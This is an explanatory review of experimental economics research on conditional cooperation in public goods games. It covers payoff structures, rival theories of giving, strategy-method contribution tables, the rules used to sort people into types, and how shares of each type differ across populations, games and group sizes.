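# Conditional Cooperation: Experimental Evidence That People Give More When Others Give

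## The public goods game and what rival theories predict

Conditional cooperation is the tendency of people to contribute more to a public good when others contribute, or when they expect others to. Economists call a good public if people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. Examples include clean beaches, trade unions, medical charities and public radio stations. Anyone who cares only about money does best to let others pay. Yet the British lifeboat service runs on voluntary contributions. Sugden (1984) used it as one of the opening examples in *Reciprocity*, which argued for a new theory of giving.

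People might give less when others give. If others have already paid for a lifeboat, for example, one more donation does less good, and a sensible donor might give the money to another cause. Fundraisers who announce how many people have donated expect the opposite, that the news will lead people to give more. Economists and psychologists have mostly tested these predictions with a simple laboratory game, in which they can calculate what each motive would lead a person to do.

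### The game

In the public goods game, as Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, set it up, four people each receive 20 tokens, which are worth real money. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put nothing in. A player therefore earns:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

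The 0.4 is the marginal return, or "marginal per capita return" in the literature. If all four keep their tokens, each earns 20. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each earns 32. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the three contributors earn 24 each. The table gives one player's earnings for each number of full contributors among the other three.

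| Others who contribute all 20 | Earnings if the player keeps 20 | Earnings if the player contributes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 |
| One | 28 | 16 |
| Two | 36 | 24 |
| Three | 44 | 32 |

Keeping the tokens pays 12 more than contributing them in every row. A contributed token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, a net loss of 0.6 whatever the other players do. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning the choice that earns a player most whatever the others choose. But the group gains from each contributed token, which pays out 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 in total. Individual and group interests conflict whenever the marginal return is between 1 divided by the number of players (here 0.25) and 1. Below that range a contribution loses the group money, and above it even a selfish player would contribute.

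Real players do not follow the dominant strategy. *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* (Keser and van Winden, 2000) cites surveys which found that people put on average 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens into the pool, at least in early rounds, and less as the game goes on. Several motives could explain contributions of that size, so the average does not show which one is at work. How players respond to other people's contributions is more useful for telling the motives apart.

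### What each theory predicts

A conditional cooperator is a person who contributes more when others contribute more. The slope is the increase in a person's own contribution when the average contribution of the others rises by one token. Someone who exactly matches the others' average has a slope of 1, and a free rider, who contributes nothing whatever the others do, has a slope of 0. The definition of a conditional cooperator covers only behaviour. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that conditional cooperation could be a motive in its own right or result from another motive, such as a concern for fairness.

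The game is called linear because each token in the pool pays the same amount, however many are already there. Many real public goods are not linear, since the tenth lifeboat, for example, saves fewer lives than the first. Some of the predictions depend on the game being linear.

| Theory | What the person cares about | Slope in the linear game | Slope when extra units of the good are worth less |
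|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | Own earnings | Zero, with no contribution | Negative, or zero if giving never pays |
| Unconditional commitment | Doing what one would want everyone to do | Zero, with a full contribution | Zero |
| Pure altruism | Own earnings and the benefit to others | Zero | Negative |
| Warm glow | Own earnings and the act of giving | Zero | Zero |
| Principle of reciprocity | Own earnings, within a duty not to free ride on contributors | Positive | Positive |

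The prediction for selfish people holds only if they play once. Over many rounds, a selfish player may contribute early to keep the others contributing, so this player's contributions could rise and fall with theirs for purely strategic reasons. Fischbacher and colleagues ruled this out by having subjects play a single round. Gächter (2007) notes in *Conditional Cooperation* that every mistake by a selfish player also looks like generosity, because nobody can contribute less than zero. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) worked out in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* how altruism and error together would spread contributions across the possible range. But random mistakes give no reason to expect people to contribute more when others do.

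Pure altruism can predict contributing everything or nothing, depending on how much a player values the others' earnings. Suppose an altruist values a token in someone else's hands at a fixed fraction of a token in her own. Contributing one token costs her 0.6 tokens and gives the other three players a total of 1.2, so she contributes if the fraction is above one half. The same calculation applies to every token, so she contributes either all 20 or none. Her slope is zero because the others' contributions don't affect the calculation. Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, likewise take altruism to imply the same contribution in the linear game however much others give.

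When each extra unit of a charity's output is worth less than the last, an altruist gives less as others give more, which economists call crowding out. She values the charity's work no matter who pays for it, so we can treat other people's gifts as part of her own budget. Suppose she has 20 to spend and wants 30% of this combined budget to go to the charity. If nobody else gives, she gives 6. If others give 5, the combined budget is 25, she wants the charity to have 7.50, and she adds the missing 2.50. If others give 10, the charity already has more than the 9 she wants it to have, so she gives nothing.

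Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) found crowding out in *Why Do People Give?*. They paired each participant with a child whose house a fire had damaged. The participant could give money for the child's books, which only the experimenters also funded. When the experimenters moved a dollar from the participant's budget to the books, the participant gave about 97 cents less if the experimenters were giving little, and about 82 cents less if they were giving a lot. These donors were close to pure altruists, treating someone else's gift as a substitute for their own. This is evidence against the view that giving encourages giving, at least for charities where a donor can see that the need has been met.

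Some researchers expect altruists to cut back in the linear game as well. Croson (2007), in *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity*, derives a negative slope by assuming that each further token is worth less to the altruist, whether she or the others receive it. Ashley, Ball and Eckel (2010), in *Motives for Giving*, also predict a negative slope, reasoning that an altruist cares only about the total amount of the good. Researchers therefore disagree on whether altruism implies a slope of zero or below zero, and the answer depends on how quickly the value of extra tokens is assumed to fall.

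Warm glow predicts that a player will contribute the same amount whatever others give. The term comes from *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990), which describes donors who get satisfaction from giving itself, alongside motives such as guilt, sympathy and social pressure. A player moved by warm glow contributes until the satisfaction from one more token equals the 0.6 it costs, and other people's contributions change neither amount. Most economists who study charity now assume a mixture of warm glow and altruism, called impure altruism, which predicts weaker crowding out than altruism alone.

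Some people might instead follow a moral rule and contribute what they would want everyone to contribute. If all four players contribute the same amount, each earns 20 plus 0.6 times that amount, so the rule calls for contributing all 20 tokens. Sugden calls this rule the principle of unconditional commitment and doubts that many people could live by it. It is hard to see why someone should be obliged to help the rest of a group who refuse to help in return.

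Sugden proposes the principle of reciprocity as an alternative. Suppose that in any group a person belongs to, every other member contributes at least a certain amount. If the equal contribution she would most like every member to make, herself included, is at least that large, she must contribute at least that amount. Otherwise, she has no obligation to this group to match the others. She is free to pursue her own interests as long as she meets these obligations. The principle never requires her to contribute more than everyone else in the group, which removes the complaint about unfairness.

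"Any group" includes any subset of the players. Suppose that in the standard game the other three players contribute 20, 10 and 0. The player and the two contributors form a group of three, and if all three put in one more token, each gets back 1.2. She would therefore like all three to contribute everything. Both of the others contribute at least 10, so she owes 10 despite the free rider. She would owe 15 if the contribution of 10 rose to 15, but she would still owe 10 if the contribution of 20 fell to 18, because two players who each put in one more token get back only 0.8 each, and she would not want such a pair to contribute at all. Croson restates the principle as a duty to match the lowest contribution in the group, which would mean that a single free rider cancels everyone's obligations, a consequence Sugden explicitly rejects.

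Reciprocity in this sense does not guarantee cooperation. If nobody contributes, nobody is obliged to, so four perfectly moral players can end up with an empty pool even though each would gladly contribute 20 if sure the others would too. Sugden counts this in the theory's favour, since voluntary provision sometimes works and often fails. He later observed in *Reciprocity as mutual benefit* that economists now usually use "reciprocity" to mean rewarding kind intentions and punishing unkind ones, which is different from doing one's part in a joint undertaking.

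A positive slope is informative because most of the theories in the table do not predict one. Someone who contributes more when others do, in a single round with no later rounds to influence, is probably not acting on selfishness, unconditional commitment, altruism or warm glow alone. We can't rule these out entirely, because every token that others contribute makes the player 0.4 richer, and richer people may be more generous. But for this to produce a steep slope, the player would have to care noticeably less about extra money after gains as small as those in the experiment. Subjects in the study by Fischbacher and colleagues earned about $21 on average.

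The slope is much less useful for choosing among the theories that do predict a rise, since inequality aversion (a dislike of earning more or less than others) and conformity can also produce a positive slope. A slope of zero fits both a free rider who contributes nothing and a committed contributor who always gives 20, so telling them apart requires looking at the level of their contributions.

### Contributions, beliefs and the number of contributors

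Researchers use "conditional cooperation" for at least three claims. One is that people contribute more when others actually contribute more. To test this claim, subjects must know the others' contributions before choosing their own, or state in advance how they would respond to each possible amount, as Fischbacher and colleagues' subjects did.

Chaudhuri's (2010) survey of the field, *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, describes conditional cooperators as people whose contributions rise with their beliefs about the group's average contribution. When all players choose at once, they can respond only to what they expect others to give. Croson asked 24 students, in groups of four with a marginal return of 0.5, to guess before each round what the other three would contribute, and paid them for accuracy. Converted into slopes, her estimates are about 0.6 for the guessed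 contributions and 0.5 for the actual ones. The two figures are close because the guesses were fairly accurate, but guesses can be wrong. Gächter points out that a conditional cooperator who wrongly expects others to give nothing will also give nothing, and so will look like a free rider. The correlation between guesses and contributions can also arise in reverse, if people who have decided to contribute assume that others will do the same.

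The remaining claim concerns how many people contribute rather than how much. If the three other players put in 20, 0 and 0 tokens, their average is the same as if they put in 7, 7 and 6. Under the principle of reciprocity, a player owes nothing in the first case and 7 tokens in the second, while a player who responds only to the average would give the same amount in both. This difference is easy to overlook in fieldwork. Gächter cites two field experiments as support for conditional cooperation. In one, Zurich students were told what share of students had donated to two university funds, and in the other, callers to a radio station were told how much one other member had pledged, but a person could respond to one kind of information and ignore the other.

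Early laboratory evidence did not separate these claims. Keser and van Winden had 160 students play 25 rounds. When players had given more or less than the others' average and then changed their contribution, they moved towards that average about 80 per cent of the time. This is suggestive but indirect, because a player who picked numbers at random would also tend to give less after a high contribution and more after a low one.

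## How the response to others' contributions is measured, and how common it is

Fischbacher and colleagues measured how people respond to others' contributions by asking each subject to write down in advance how much she would give at every possible level of contributions by others. Economists call this the strategy method and credit it to Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1967. In ordinary play, a subject sees only the amounts her own group happens to contribute, so researchers can't observe how she would respond to other amounts. The strategy method also separates people's willingness to contribute from their expectations about others, so a conditional cooperator who expects others to give little isn't mistaken for a free rider.

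### The contribution table

The 44 subjects were first-year students at the University of Zurich in fields other than economics. They played the standard game once, in groups of four. Before playing, they answered ten questions about how contributions determine earnings, and all of them got every answer right. Each then made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen.

Each subject made two decisions. One was an unconditional contribution of 0 to 20 tokens, as in any public goods game. The other was a contribution table with 21 rows, one for each possible average contribution by the other three group members, rounded to a whole token. In each row, the subject entered how many tokens she would contribute if the others contributed that average.

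Either decision could affect a subject's earnings. Each member of a group had a number from 1 to 4, and after everyone finished, one participant threw a four-sided die. The member whose number came up contributed according to her table, and the other three contributed their unconditional amounts. A subject couldn't know which row of her table would matter, so a careless entry anywhere might cost her money.

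In Fischbacher and colleagues' example, four members choose unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die picks the fourth member. The other three contribute 6 on average. The fourth member has entered 5 in the row for an average of 6, so she contributes 5 instead of her unconditional 10. The pool holds 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens and pays each member 0.4 × 23 = 9.2.

| Member | Contribution that counts | Tokens kept | Received from the pool | Earnings |
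|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 9.2 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 9.2 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 9.2 | 21.2 |
| 4 | 5 (from her table) | 15 | 9.2 | 24.2 |

If the fourth member had entered 0 in that row, the pool would have held 18 tokens and she would have earned 27.2. Her entry of 5 therefore cost her 3 tokens and gave each of the others 2. Someone who cares only about her own earnings would enter 0 in all 21 rows.

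Subjects played only once, so those whose tables rose with the others' average can't have been trying to build a reputation. The other three had already committed their tokens when an entry took effect, couldn't reward or punish it later, and didn't learn whose table had counted.

The unconditional contribution is harder to interpret because it depends on what a subject expects from the others. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that even a selfish subject might contribute if she expects the member chosen by the die to be a conditional cooperator, who will then give more. But the incentive is weak, because one extra token raises the average of three people by only a third of a token. If the fourth member matches that average exactly, she gives about a third of a token more, which returns 0.13 to the selfish subject, who has given up 0.6. Even if rounding leads the fourth member to give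 a full extra token, the return is only 0.4.

### What the Zurich students did

Half of the subjects were conditional cooperators, and almost a third were free riders.

| Type | Subjects | Share | Average unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 | 50% | 8.4 |
| Free riders | 13 | 30% | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | 14% | 9.0 |
| Other | 3 | 7% | 12.7 |

Four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly in every row. Most of the rest had tables that rose or stayed level from row to row, and a few had small dips. All 13 free riders entered zero in all 21 rows. The six subjects with hump-shaped tables came close to matching the others up to an average of about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. None of the theories in the previous section predicts this pattern in the linear game. Of the three remaining subjects, one entered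 a single token in every row, and the other two followed no recognisable pattern.

The average unconditional contribution was 6.7 tokens, about a third of what subjects had. Free riders gave much less than conditional cooperators in these contributions too, so the tables give some information about behaviour in the ordinary version of the game. In a questionnaire after the experiment, subjects filled in the table again with no money at stake and gave almost identical answers.

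Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a self-serving bias. Only 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. A subject with this bias might enter 3 when the others average 5 and 12 when they average 20. Her slope of 0.6 is a strong response, but she gives less than the others' average in both cases. She may be compromising between doing her part and keeping her money, though the experiment can't confirm that motive.

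Averages alone would hide the differences between types. Hiraishi and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, had Japanese subjects fill in a similar table. The average entry rose from 1.0 token when the others gave nothing to 10.0 when they gave everything, a slope of about 0.46. The paper's coefficient of 0.996 is standardised, so it measures how closely the averages follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. A population in which everybody gave about half of the others' average would produce nearly the same line.

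But individual entries varied more as the others gave more. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, rose from 3.4 tokens in the first row to 9.1 in the last. With an average of 10, the standard deviation can be at most 10, which happens only if half the subjects give everything and half give nothing. So when the others gave everything, the Japanese subjects came close to splitting into full contributors and free riders.

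### Sorting people into types

Fischbacher and colleagues counted a subject as a free rider only if she entered zero in all 21 rows. To identify conditional cooperators whose tables had dips, they used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if a subject's entries always rise with the others' average and close to 0 if the entries show no trend. They counted a subject as a conditional cooperator if the correlation was positive and would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They picked out hump-shaped tables by eye and put everyone else in a residual category.

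The weakness of this rule is that a rank correlation depends on the order of the entries and hardly at all on their size. Suppose someone enters 0 when the others average less than 10 tokens and 1 when they average 10 or more. Her rank correlation is about 0.87, easily high enough to classify her as a conditional cooperator, although she never gives more than one token. Someone who enters 1 in every row always gives at least as much, yet falls into the residual category.

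A hump-shaped table can fit two types at once, because the overall correlation can still be positive if the entries rise for most of the table and fall only near the end. Later researchers have tried to make the test more exact. *No association between genetic variants in MAOA, OXTR, and AVPR1a and cooperative strategies*, a genetic study, split each table at every possible point and checked for a rising part followed by a falling one. It also defined free riding more loosely, to cover anyone whose highest entry was 4 tokens or fewer.

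In *Identifying discrete behavioural types* (2018), Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy reanalysed six earlier studies, using a statistical method called hierarchical clustering to group people with similar tables. The same researchers report in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (2022) that the 551 participants had filled in 397 different tables, 381 of which belonged to one person each. Only two tables were common, one with zero in every row and one that exactly matched others' contributions. Sorting people into a small set of types therefore simplifies their responses a good deal.

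Four clusters covered about 90% of the participants. Own-maximisers gave little or nothing, strong conditional cooperators (38.8% of the sample) matched the others almost exactly, weak conditional cooperators gave about half as much as the others, and unconditional high contributors gave nearly everything whatever the others gave. To classify new subjects, Fallucchi and colleagues add up the gaps between the 21 entries in a subject's table and each typical pattern, and assign her to the nearest one. If her entries form a straight line starting at zero, a slope below 0.25 makes her an own-maximiser, a slope between 0.25 and 0.75 a weak conditional cooperator, and a steeper slope a strong one. This method accounts for how much people give, which the rank correlation ignores.

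Schäffer, Král and Kun (2025), in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, object to calling people cooperators when they consistently give less than everyone else. They asked 265 people in Hungary, mostly students, to fill in a contribution table online. Under the original rule, 80.4% were conditional cooperators and 6.8% were free riders. They then counted people as cooperators only if they always gave more than three-quarters of their money or never gave less than the others' average. Free riders were people who always gave less than a quarter of their money, or who gave less than the others without ever giving more. Under these definitions, the same answers produced 60.7% cooperators and 24.2% free riders.

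The Hungarian respondents earned nothing from their decisions, and 42.6% of them matched the others' contributions exactly, compared with 9% in Zurich. The gap is large enough to suggest that more people match when no money is at stake, although Schäffer and colleagues cite studies in which paying people made no difference to contributions.

*Cooperation in the face of disaster* uses another rule. It fits a straight line relating each player's contributions over repeated rounds to the others' average in the previous round, and counts a player as a free rider if the whole line lies below half of what she could give. An imaginary person who always gives 40% of the others' average shows the effect of these choices. She gives nothing when they give nothing, 4 tokens when they average 10, and 8 when they average 20.

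| Rule | Her type |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Fischbacher and colleagues) | Conditional cooperator |
| Nearest typical pattern (Fallucchi and colleagues) | Weak conditional cooperator |
| Comparison with exact matching (Schäffer and colleagues) | Conditional free rider |
| Fitted line (*Cooperation in the face of disaster*) | Free rider |

A statement such as "60% of people are conditional cooperators" means little without the rule used to classify them. Most studies use some version of the rank correlation, under which people are conditional cooperators if they tend to give more when others give more, however little they give.

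### How common each type is

A sample of 44 students can give only a rough idea of how common the types are. If half of a sample that size are conditional cooperators, the share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, collected data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations. Researchers had not applied the criteria consistently, so Thöni and Volk tightened the definitions and reclassified everyone. Conditional cooperators made up 61.3%, free riders 19.2% and people with hump-shaped tables 10.4%. The remaining 9% or so fit none of these types. Hardly anyone contributed a substantial amount regardless of what others did.

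These results support the main finding from Zurich, with somewhat more conditional cooperators and fewer free riders. Two theories from the previous section, pure altruism with a high enough regard for others and the rule of doing what one would want everyone to do, predict a full contribution in every row of the linear game, but very few people contribute this way.

Later papers don't always report the shares correctly. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (2026) gives the 10.4% as the share of full contributors, which contradicts Thöni and Volk's conclusion that such people are very rare. The same paper reports 58.4% conditional cooperators in a different collection of experiments and treats this as agreement with the 61.3%. But it counts anyone who gives between 10% and 90% of their tokens in the first round as a conditional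 cooperator. A single contribution can't show how a person responds to others, so the similar percentage doesn't replicate the earlier result.

Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, offer an evolutionary explanation for hump-shaped strategies. In their simulations, these strategies spread in groups of about 7 to 13 when the group needs a certain level of contributions to produce much of the good, and they survive alongside unconditional contributors. The model shows how they could persist, but it doesn't establish why students use them in a linear game with four players.

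### Differences between populations

Most of the early subjects were students in a few rich countries. Schäffer and colleagues compiled the results of about fifty samples, and the table gives a selection, including the comparison of three continents by Kocher and colleagues (2008), the Russian study by Herrmann and Thöni (2009), the work of Martinsson and colleagues (2013) in Colombia and Vietnam, and the comparison of four countries by Weber and colleagues (2023). A dash means the compilation gives no figure.

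| Sample | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2008) | 36 | 80.6% | 8.3% | – |
| Austria (2008) | 36 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Japan (2008) | 36 | 41.7% | 36.1% | 11.1% |
| Russia (2009) | 160 | 55.5% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Colombia (2013) | 48 | 62.5% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Vietnam (2013) | 48 | 50.0% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Denmark, representative sample (2014) | 1,366 | 68% | 15% | – |
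| United States (2023) | 106 | 55% | 11% | 22.6% |
| United Kingdom (2023) | 88 | 52% | 22% | 18.2% |
| Morocco (2023) | 80 | 48% | 8% | 28.7% |
| Turkey (2023) | 86 | 47% | 20% | 7% |

Conditional cooperators are the largest group in every one of these samples, and the Danish sample suggests that the pattern is not limited to students. Differences between countries are harder to interpret because samples from the same country also vary widely. American samples in the compilation range from 48% to 81% conditional cooperators, and British ones from 38% to 71%. Kocher and colleagues found almost twice as many conditional cooperators in the United States as in Austria or Japan, a gap too wide to be chance alone, even with 36 people per country. But a difference between two countries may come from who took part, how the experimenters explained the game, or which sorting rule they used.

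Weber and colleagues found that the shares of conditional cooperators in four quite different societies were within eight percentage points of each other. The behaviour of the other participants varied more. Free riders made up 8% of the Moroccan sample and 22% of the British one, and hump-shaped tables were four times as common in Morocco as in Turkey.

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages. Of the players, 48.4% were classified as conditional cooperators and 8.5% as free riders, which is similar to the figures from Morocco. But 40% fitted none of the standard types, far more than in Thöni and Volk's data.

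The largest recent comparison across societies, *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* by Jin, Romano and colleagues (2025), is less informative about conditional cooperation than its size suggests. Its 3,371 participants, from countries including Egypt, Japan, Lebanon, Spain and the United States, played in pairs, and each had 10 units of money to keep or contribute. Each player received 10 units if the pair contributed at least 12 in total, or 15 if the pair contributed at least 16. Below 12, the pair lost its contributions. Participants also guessed what their partner would give, and the researchers counted a contribution as conditional cooperation if it equalled the guess.

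In this game, unlike the standard one, a player can maximise her own earnings by matching her partner's contribution. Suppose she expects her partner to contribute 8. If she also contributes 8, she keeps 2 and receives 15, for a total of 17. She would earn 16 by contributing 4, and 10 by contributing nothing. So a person who matches her partner may simply be acting selfishly.

Average contributions were similar everywhere, from 57% of the money in Japan to 67% in Türkiye. Jin and colleagues also found that people who thought their society highly valued defending a family's reputation were slightly more likely to match the contribution they expected from their partner, and less likely to exceed it. The study shows that people in many societies contribute when contributing can pay off, but it doesn't measure how many would respond to others at a cost to themselves.

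### Whether people keep their type

If conditional cooperation is a stable trait, a person who shows it in one game should show it in others. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, had the same people play a public goods game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses whether to cooperate, and the other sees that choice before making her own. The second player always earns more by not cooperating, so cooperating only with a cooperative partner corresponds to a contribution table that rises with others' contributions. People who did this also matched others' contributions in the public goods game significantly more closely than the rest did. The prisoner's dilemma identified selfish people less reliably, which is understandable because its two choices can't capture someone who would give a little.

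A person can also follow the same rule in two games and produce different tables. Fallucchi and colleagues (2022) had each participant play the standard game and three variants in which contributing some tokens was profitable. In one variant, a player earned most by contributing 7 tokens, whatever the others gave. Contributing fewer than 7 hurt both the player and the group. Most of the strong conditional cooperators from the standard game stopped matching when the others gave less than the profitable amount, but still matched them above it. Someone who entered 3 for an average of 3 in the standard game might therefore enter 7 in the variant, but enter 12 for an average of 12 in both games. She matched others in both games whenever doing so helped the group, although comparing the two tables row by row would suggest that she had changed her type.

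The payoffs also affect how many people cooperate conditionally. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) studied this using games in which one player moves before the other. More second movers returned cooperation when they had less to gain by defecting, and when defecting would harm the first mover more. In a further study, subjects played 64 such games, and most of them put a significantly positive weight on other people's earnings. The researchers conclude that conditional cooperation results from a person's concern for others combined with the incentives they face, and is not a fixed trait. On this view, the 61.3% share of conditional cooperators applies to the payoffs used in a particular set of experiments, and a different marginal return could change it.

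Most of the evidence suggests that people's types are stable over time. Schäffer and colleagues cite two studies that found stable types, by Volk and colleagues (2012) and Gächter and colleagues (2022), and one by Andreozzi and colleagues (2020) that casts doubt on this. Some subjects may also misunderstand the table, and a person who misunderstands it in the same way twice will look stable too.

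### Forest users in Ethiopia

The contribution table is of more interest if it also predicts behaviour outside games. *Conditional cooperation and costly monitoring explain success in forest commons management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) compares results from the table with the state of real forests, using 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia that each managed a forest in common. All members benefit if their forest stays healthy, but protecting it takes time and restraint, and each member would do best to leave that to the others, so the incentives are similar to those in the public goods game.

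The researchers measured members' responses to others' contributions with an experiment, their effort in monitoring the forest with a survey, and the forest's condition separately. Schäffer and colleagues report that, of 679 participants, 34.0% were conditional cooperators, 11.5% were free riders, about 3% had hump-shaped tables and about 2% always contributed the maximum. Around half fitted none of these types. The share of conditional cooperators is among the lowest in the compilation, but Rustagi and colleagues used their own criteria. For example, they allowed a free rider to make a token contribution, and counted only people who always gave the maximum as unconditional cooperators.

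Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Monitoring appeared to be an important reason, since conditional cooperators used it to stop others from taking advantage of the group. This evidence is more persuasive than agreement between two laboratory games, because the participants depended on the resource and the researchers could measure the outcome in the forest.

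However, people were not randomly assigned to groups. Years in a well-run group might make members more willing to cooperate, so the willingness shown in the contribution tables could be partly a result of good management as well as a cause of it. The comparison is also between whole groups whose members know one another and can watch what the others do, so it is weaker evidence about how an individual will respond when a charity tells her what strangers have given.

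## What people respond to: the number of contributors, the average or the lowest contribution

A charity can tell a donor how many people have given, the average gift, or the smallest gift. The standard contribution table can't show which of these affects how much people give, because each row gives only the others' average contribution. For example, the other three players might contribute 10 tokens each, or 0, 10 and 20. The average is 10 in both cases, but the number of contributors falls from three to two, and the lowest contribution falls from 10 to 0.

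A player who follows the average or the total would give the same amount in both groups. One who copies the lowest contributor would give 10 tokens in the even group and nothing in the uneven one. One who cares how many people do their part would also give more in the even group, but might still give something in the uneven one. Three people choosing between 0 and 20 tokens can produce 1,771 different combinations, even ignoring who gave which amount. That is too many to test, so researchers have had to simplify the game.

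### Groups with the same average

The experiment in *Human cooperation in groups* (van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues, 2015) includes this pair of groups. The researchers recruited 240 people in Groningen, mostly students, for a four-player game in which each player had 20 tokens and the marginal return was 0.5. Subjects stated how much they would contribute in ten situations, in which each of the other three players gave 0, 10 or 20 tokens. As in the standard design, these answers could affect earnings.

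The researchers set aside 22 people who gave the same amount in every situation, 21 of whom were free riders. The table shows how the rest responded in the six situations that form pairs with equal averages.

| Others' contributions | Others' average | Number who contribute | Average response | Gave nothing | Gave all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 10 | 6.67 | 2 | 4.32 | 41.7% | 0.5% |
| 0, 0, 20 | 6.67 | 1 | 3.74 | 53.2% | 1.8% |
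| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 3 | 7.65 | 14.7% | 1.8% |
| 0, 10, 20 | 10 | 2 | 6.90 | 30.3% | 6.9% |
| 10, 10, 20 | 13.33 | 3 | 9.42 | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| 0, 20, 20 | 13.33 | 2 | 8.30 | 31.6% | 20.6% |

In every pair, subjects gave 10 to 13% less on average to the more uneven group. Van den Berg and colleagues interpret this as a response to variation in the others' contributions, and cite three earlier studies, including Croson's, that found an effect in the same direction. But the more uneven group also always had one fewer contributor. The experiment is therefore the most direct laboratory evidence that the number of contributors might matter, but it can't separate a response to the number from a dislike of unevenness.

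People also respond to the amounts given. In three of the situations, two of the others contribute and the third gives nothing, so the number of contributors and the lowest contribution stay the same. As the two contributors' gifts rise from 10 and 10 to 10 and 20, and then to 20 and 20, the average response rises from 4.32 to 6.90 and then to 8.30. The response therefore rises by about 0.6 tokens for each one-token increase in the others' average contribution, well within the usual range for conditional cooperators. Adding or removing one contributor while holding the average constant changes the response by at most about one token.

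Few people copy the lowest contributor. When the others gave 0, 10 and 20, about 70% of subjects still gave something. A free rider does seem to stop some people from giving at all, since twice as many gave nothing here as when all three others gave 10. But subjects also gave less to the more uneven of the two groups averaging 6.67, and the lowest contribution was zero in both, so it can't fully explain why people give less to uneven groups.

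The last pair also allows a rough test of Sugden's principle of reciprocity. At this marginal return, three people who each contribute one more token get back 1.5 tokens each. If the others give 0, 20 and 20, a player is in a group of three whose other members give everything, so under the principle she should give 20. If they give 10, 10 and 20, she should give only 10. She and the player who gives 20 would only break even as a pair, so they create no clear obligation. The average response moved in the opposite direction, because many more people gave nothing when one of the others did. But the share who gave all 20 was higher when two of the others had done so, 20.6% against 13.3%. A minority may reason roughly as Sugden suggests without this being visible in the average.

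Individuals differed a good deal. About 40% of the subjects gave less to the uneven group in at least one pair and never gave more, while 25% did the reverse. Another 15% gave the same to both groups in every pair, and 20% gave more to the uneven group in some pairs and less in others. This sorting is crude, since a single different entry can put someone in either of the two main categories. But it seems to reflect a real difference, because in ten ordinary rounds played beforehand, people who gave more to uneven groups had contributed 72% more than those who gave less to them.

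What people see may also change how much they give. Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2014, *Conditioning on What?*) used a single-round game to compare people who saw each of the others' contributions with people who saw only the average. Contributions were generally higher when people saw the individual amounts, especially when those amounts were close together. Seeing the average as well weakened the effect. One plausible reason is that someone who sees only an average of 10 may suspect that one of the three others gave nothing, while seeing three contributions of 10 rules that out. If so, the standard contribution table somewhat understates how people respond to a group in which everyone contributes.

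Hartig and colleagues also found that most conditional cooperators responded mainly to the average. Among the rest, more people followed the example of a low contributor than that of a high one. That fits the Groningen results, where the average mattered most and people gave a little less to uneven groups.

### Larger groups

People might respond to the total amount contributed instead of the average. The two move together in groups of a fixed size, so the group size has to vary to tell them apart. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, had 66 students in Arizona fill in contribution tables for groups of two, four and eight. Each student completed all three, in varying order, and saw no results until the end. The marginal return was 0.7 throughout. Three student assistants sorted the participants into types by judging which type a graph of each person's answers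 most resembled.

| Group size | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Slope | Average unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 0.76 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 48.5% | 18.2% | 13.6% | 0.78 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 48.5% | 16.7% | 19.7% | 0.80 | 7.2 |

The share of conditional cooperators and the strength of their response hardly changed across the three group sizes. Two-thirds of the students kept the same type at all three sizes. The number of free riders fell from 17 to 11, but the mix of types did not differ significantly. With only 66 students, a modest change could easily go undetected. The strength of response was also measured only among people who counted as conditional cooperators at every group size, which makes similar responses across sizes more likely.

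Still, the similar slopes are strong evidence that people don't respond to the total. When the others give an average of 10 tokens, their total is 10 in a group of two and 70 in a group of eight. Someone who gave a fixed fraction of the total would therefore have a slope seven times as steep in the group of eight as in the group of two, until she ran out of tokens. The actual slopes were 0.80 and 0.76.

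The same comparison makes it harder to argue that people give more because others' contributions have made them richer. When the others' average rises by one token, a player gains 0.7 tokens in a group of two and 4.9 in a group of eight. If people gave more because of this gain, their response should be much stronger in the larger group.

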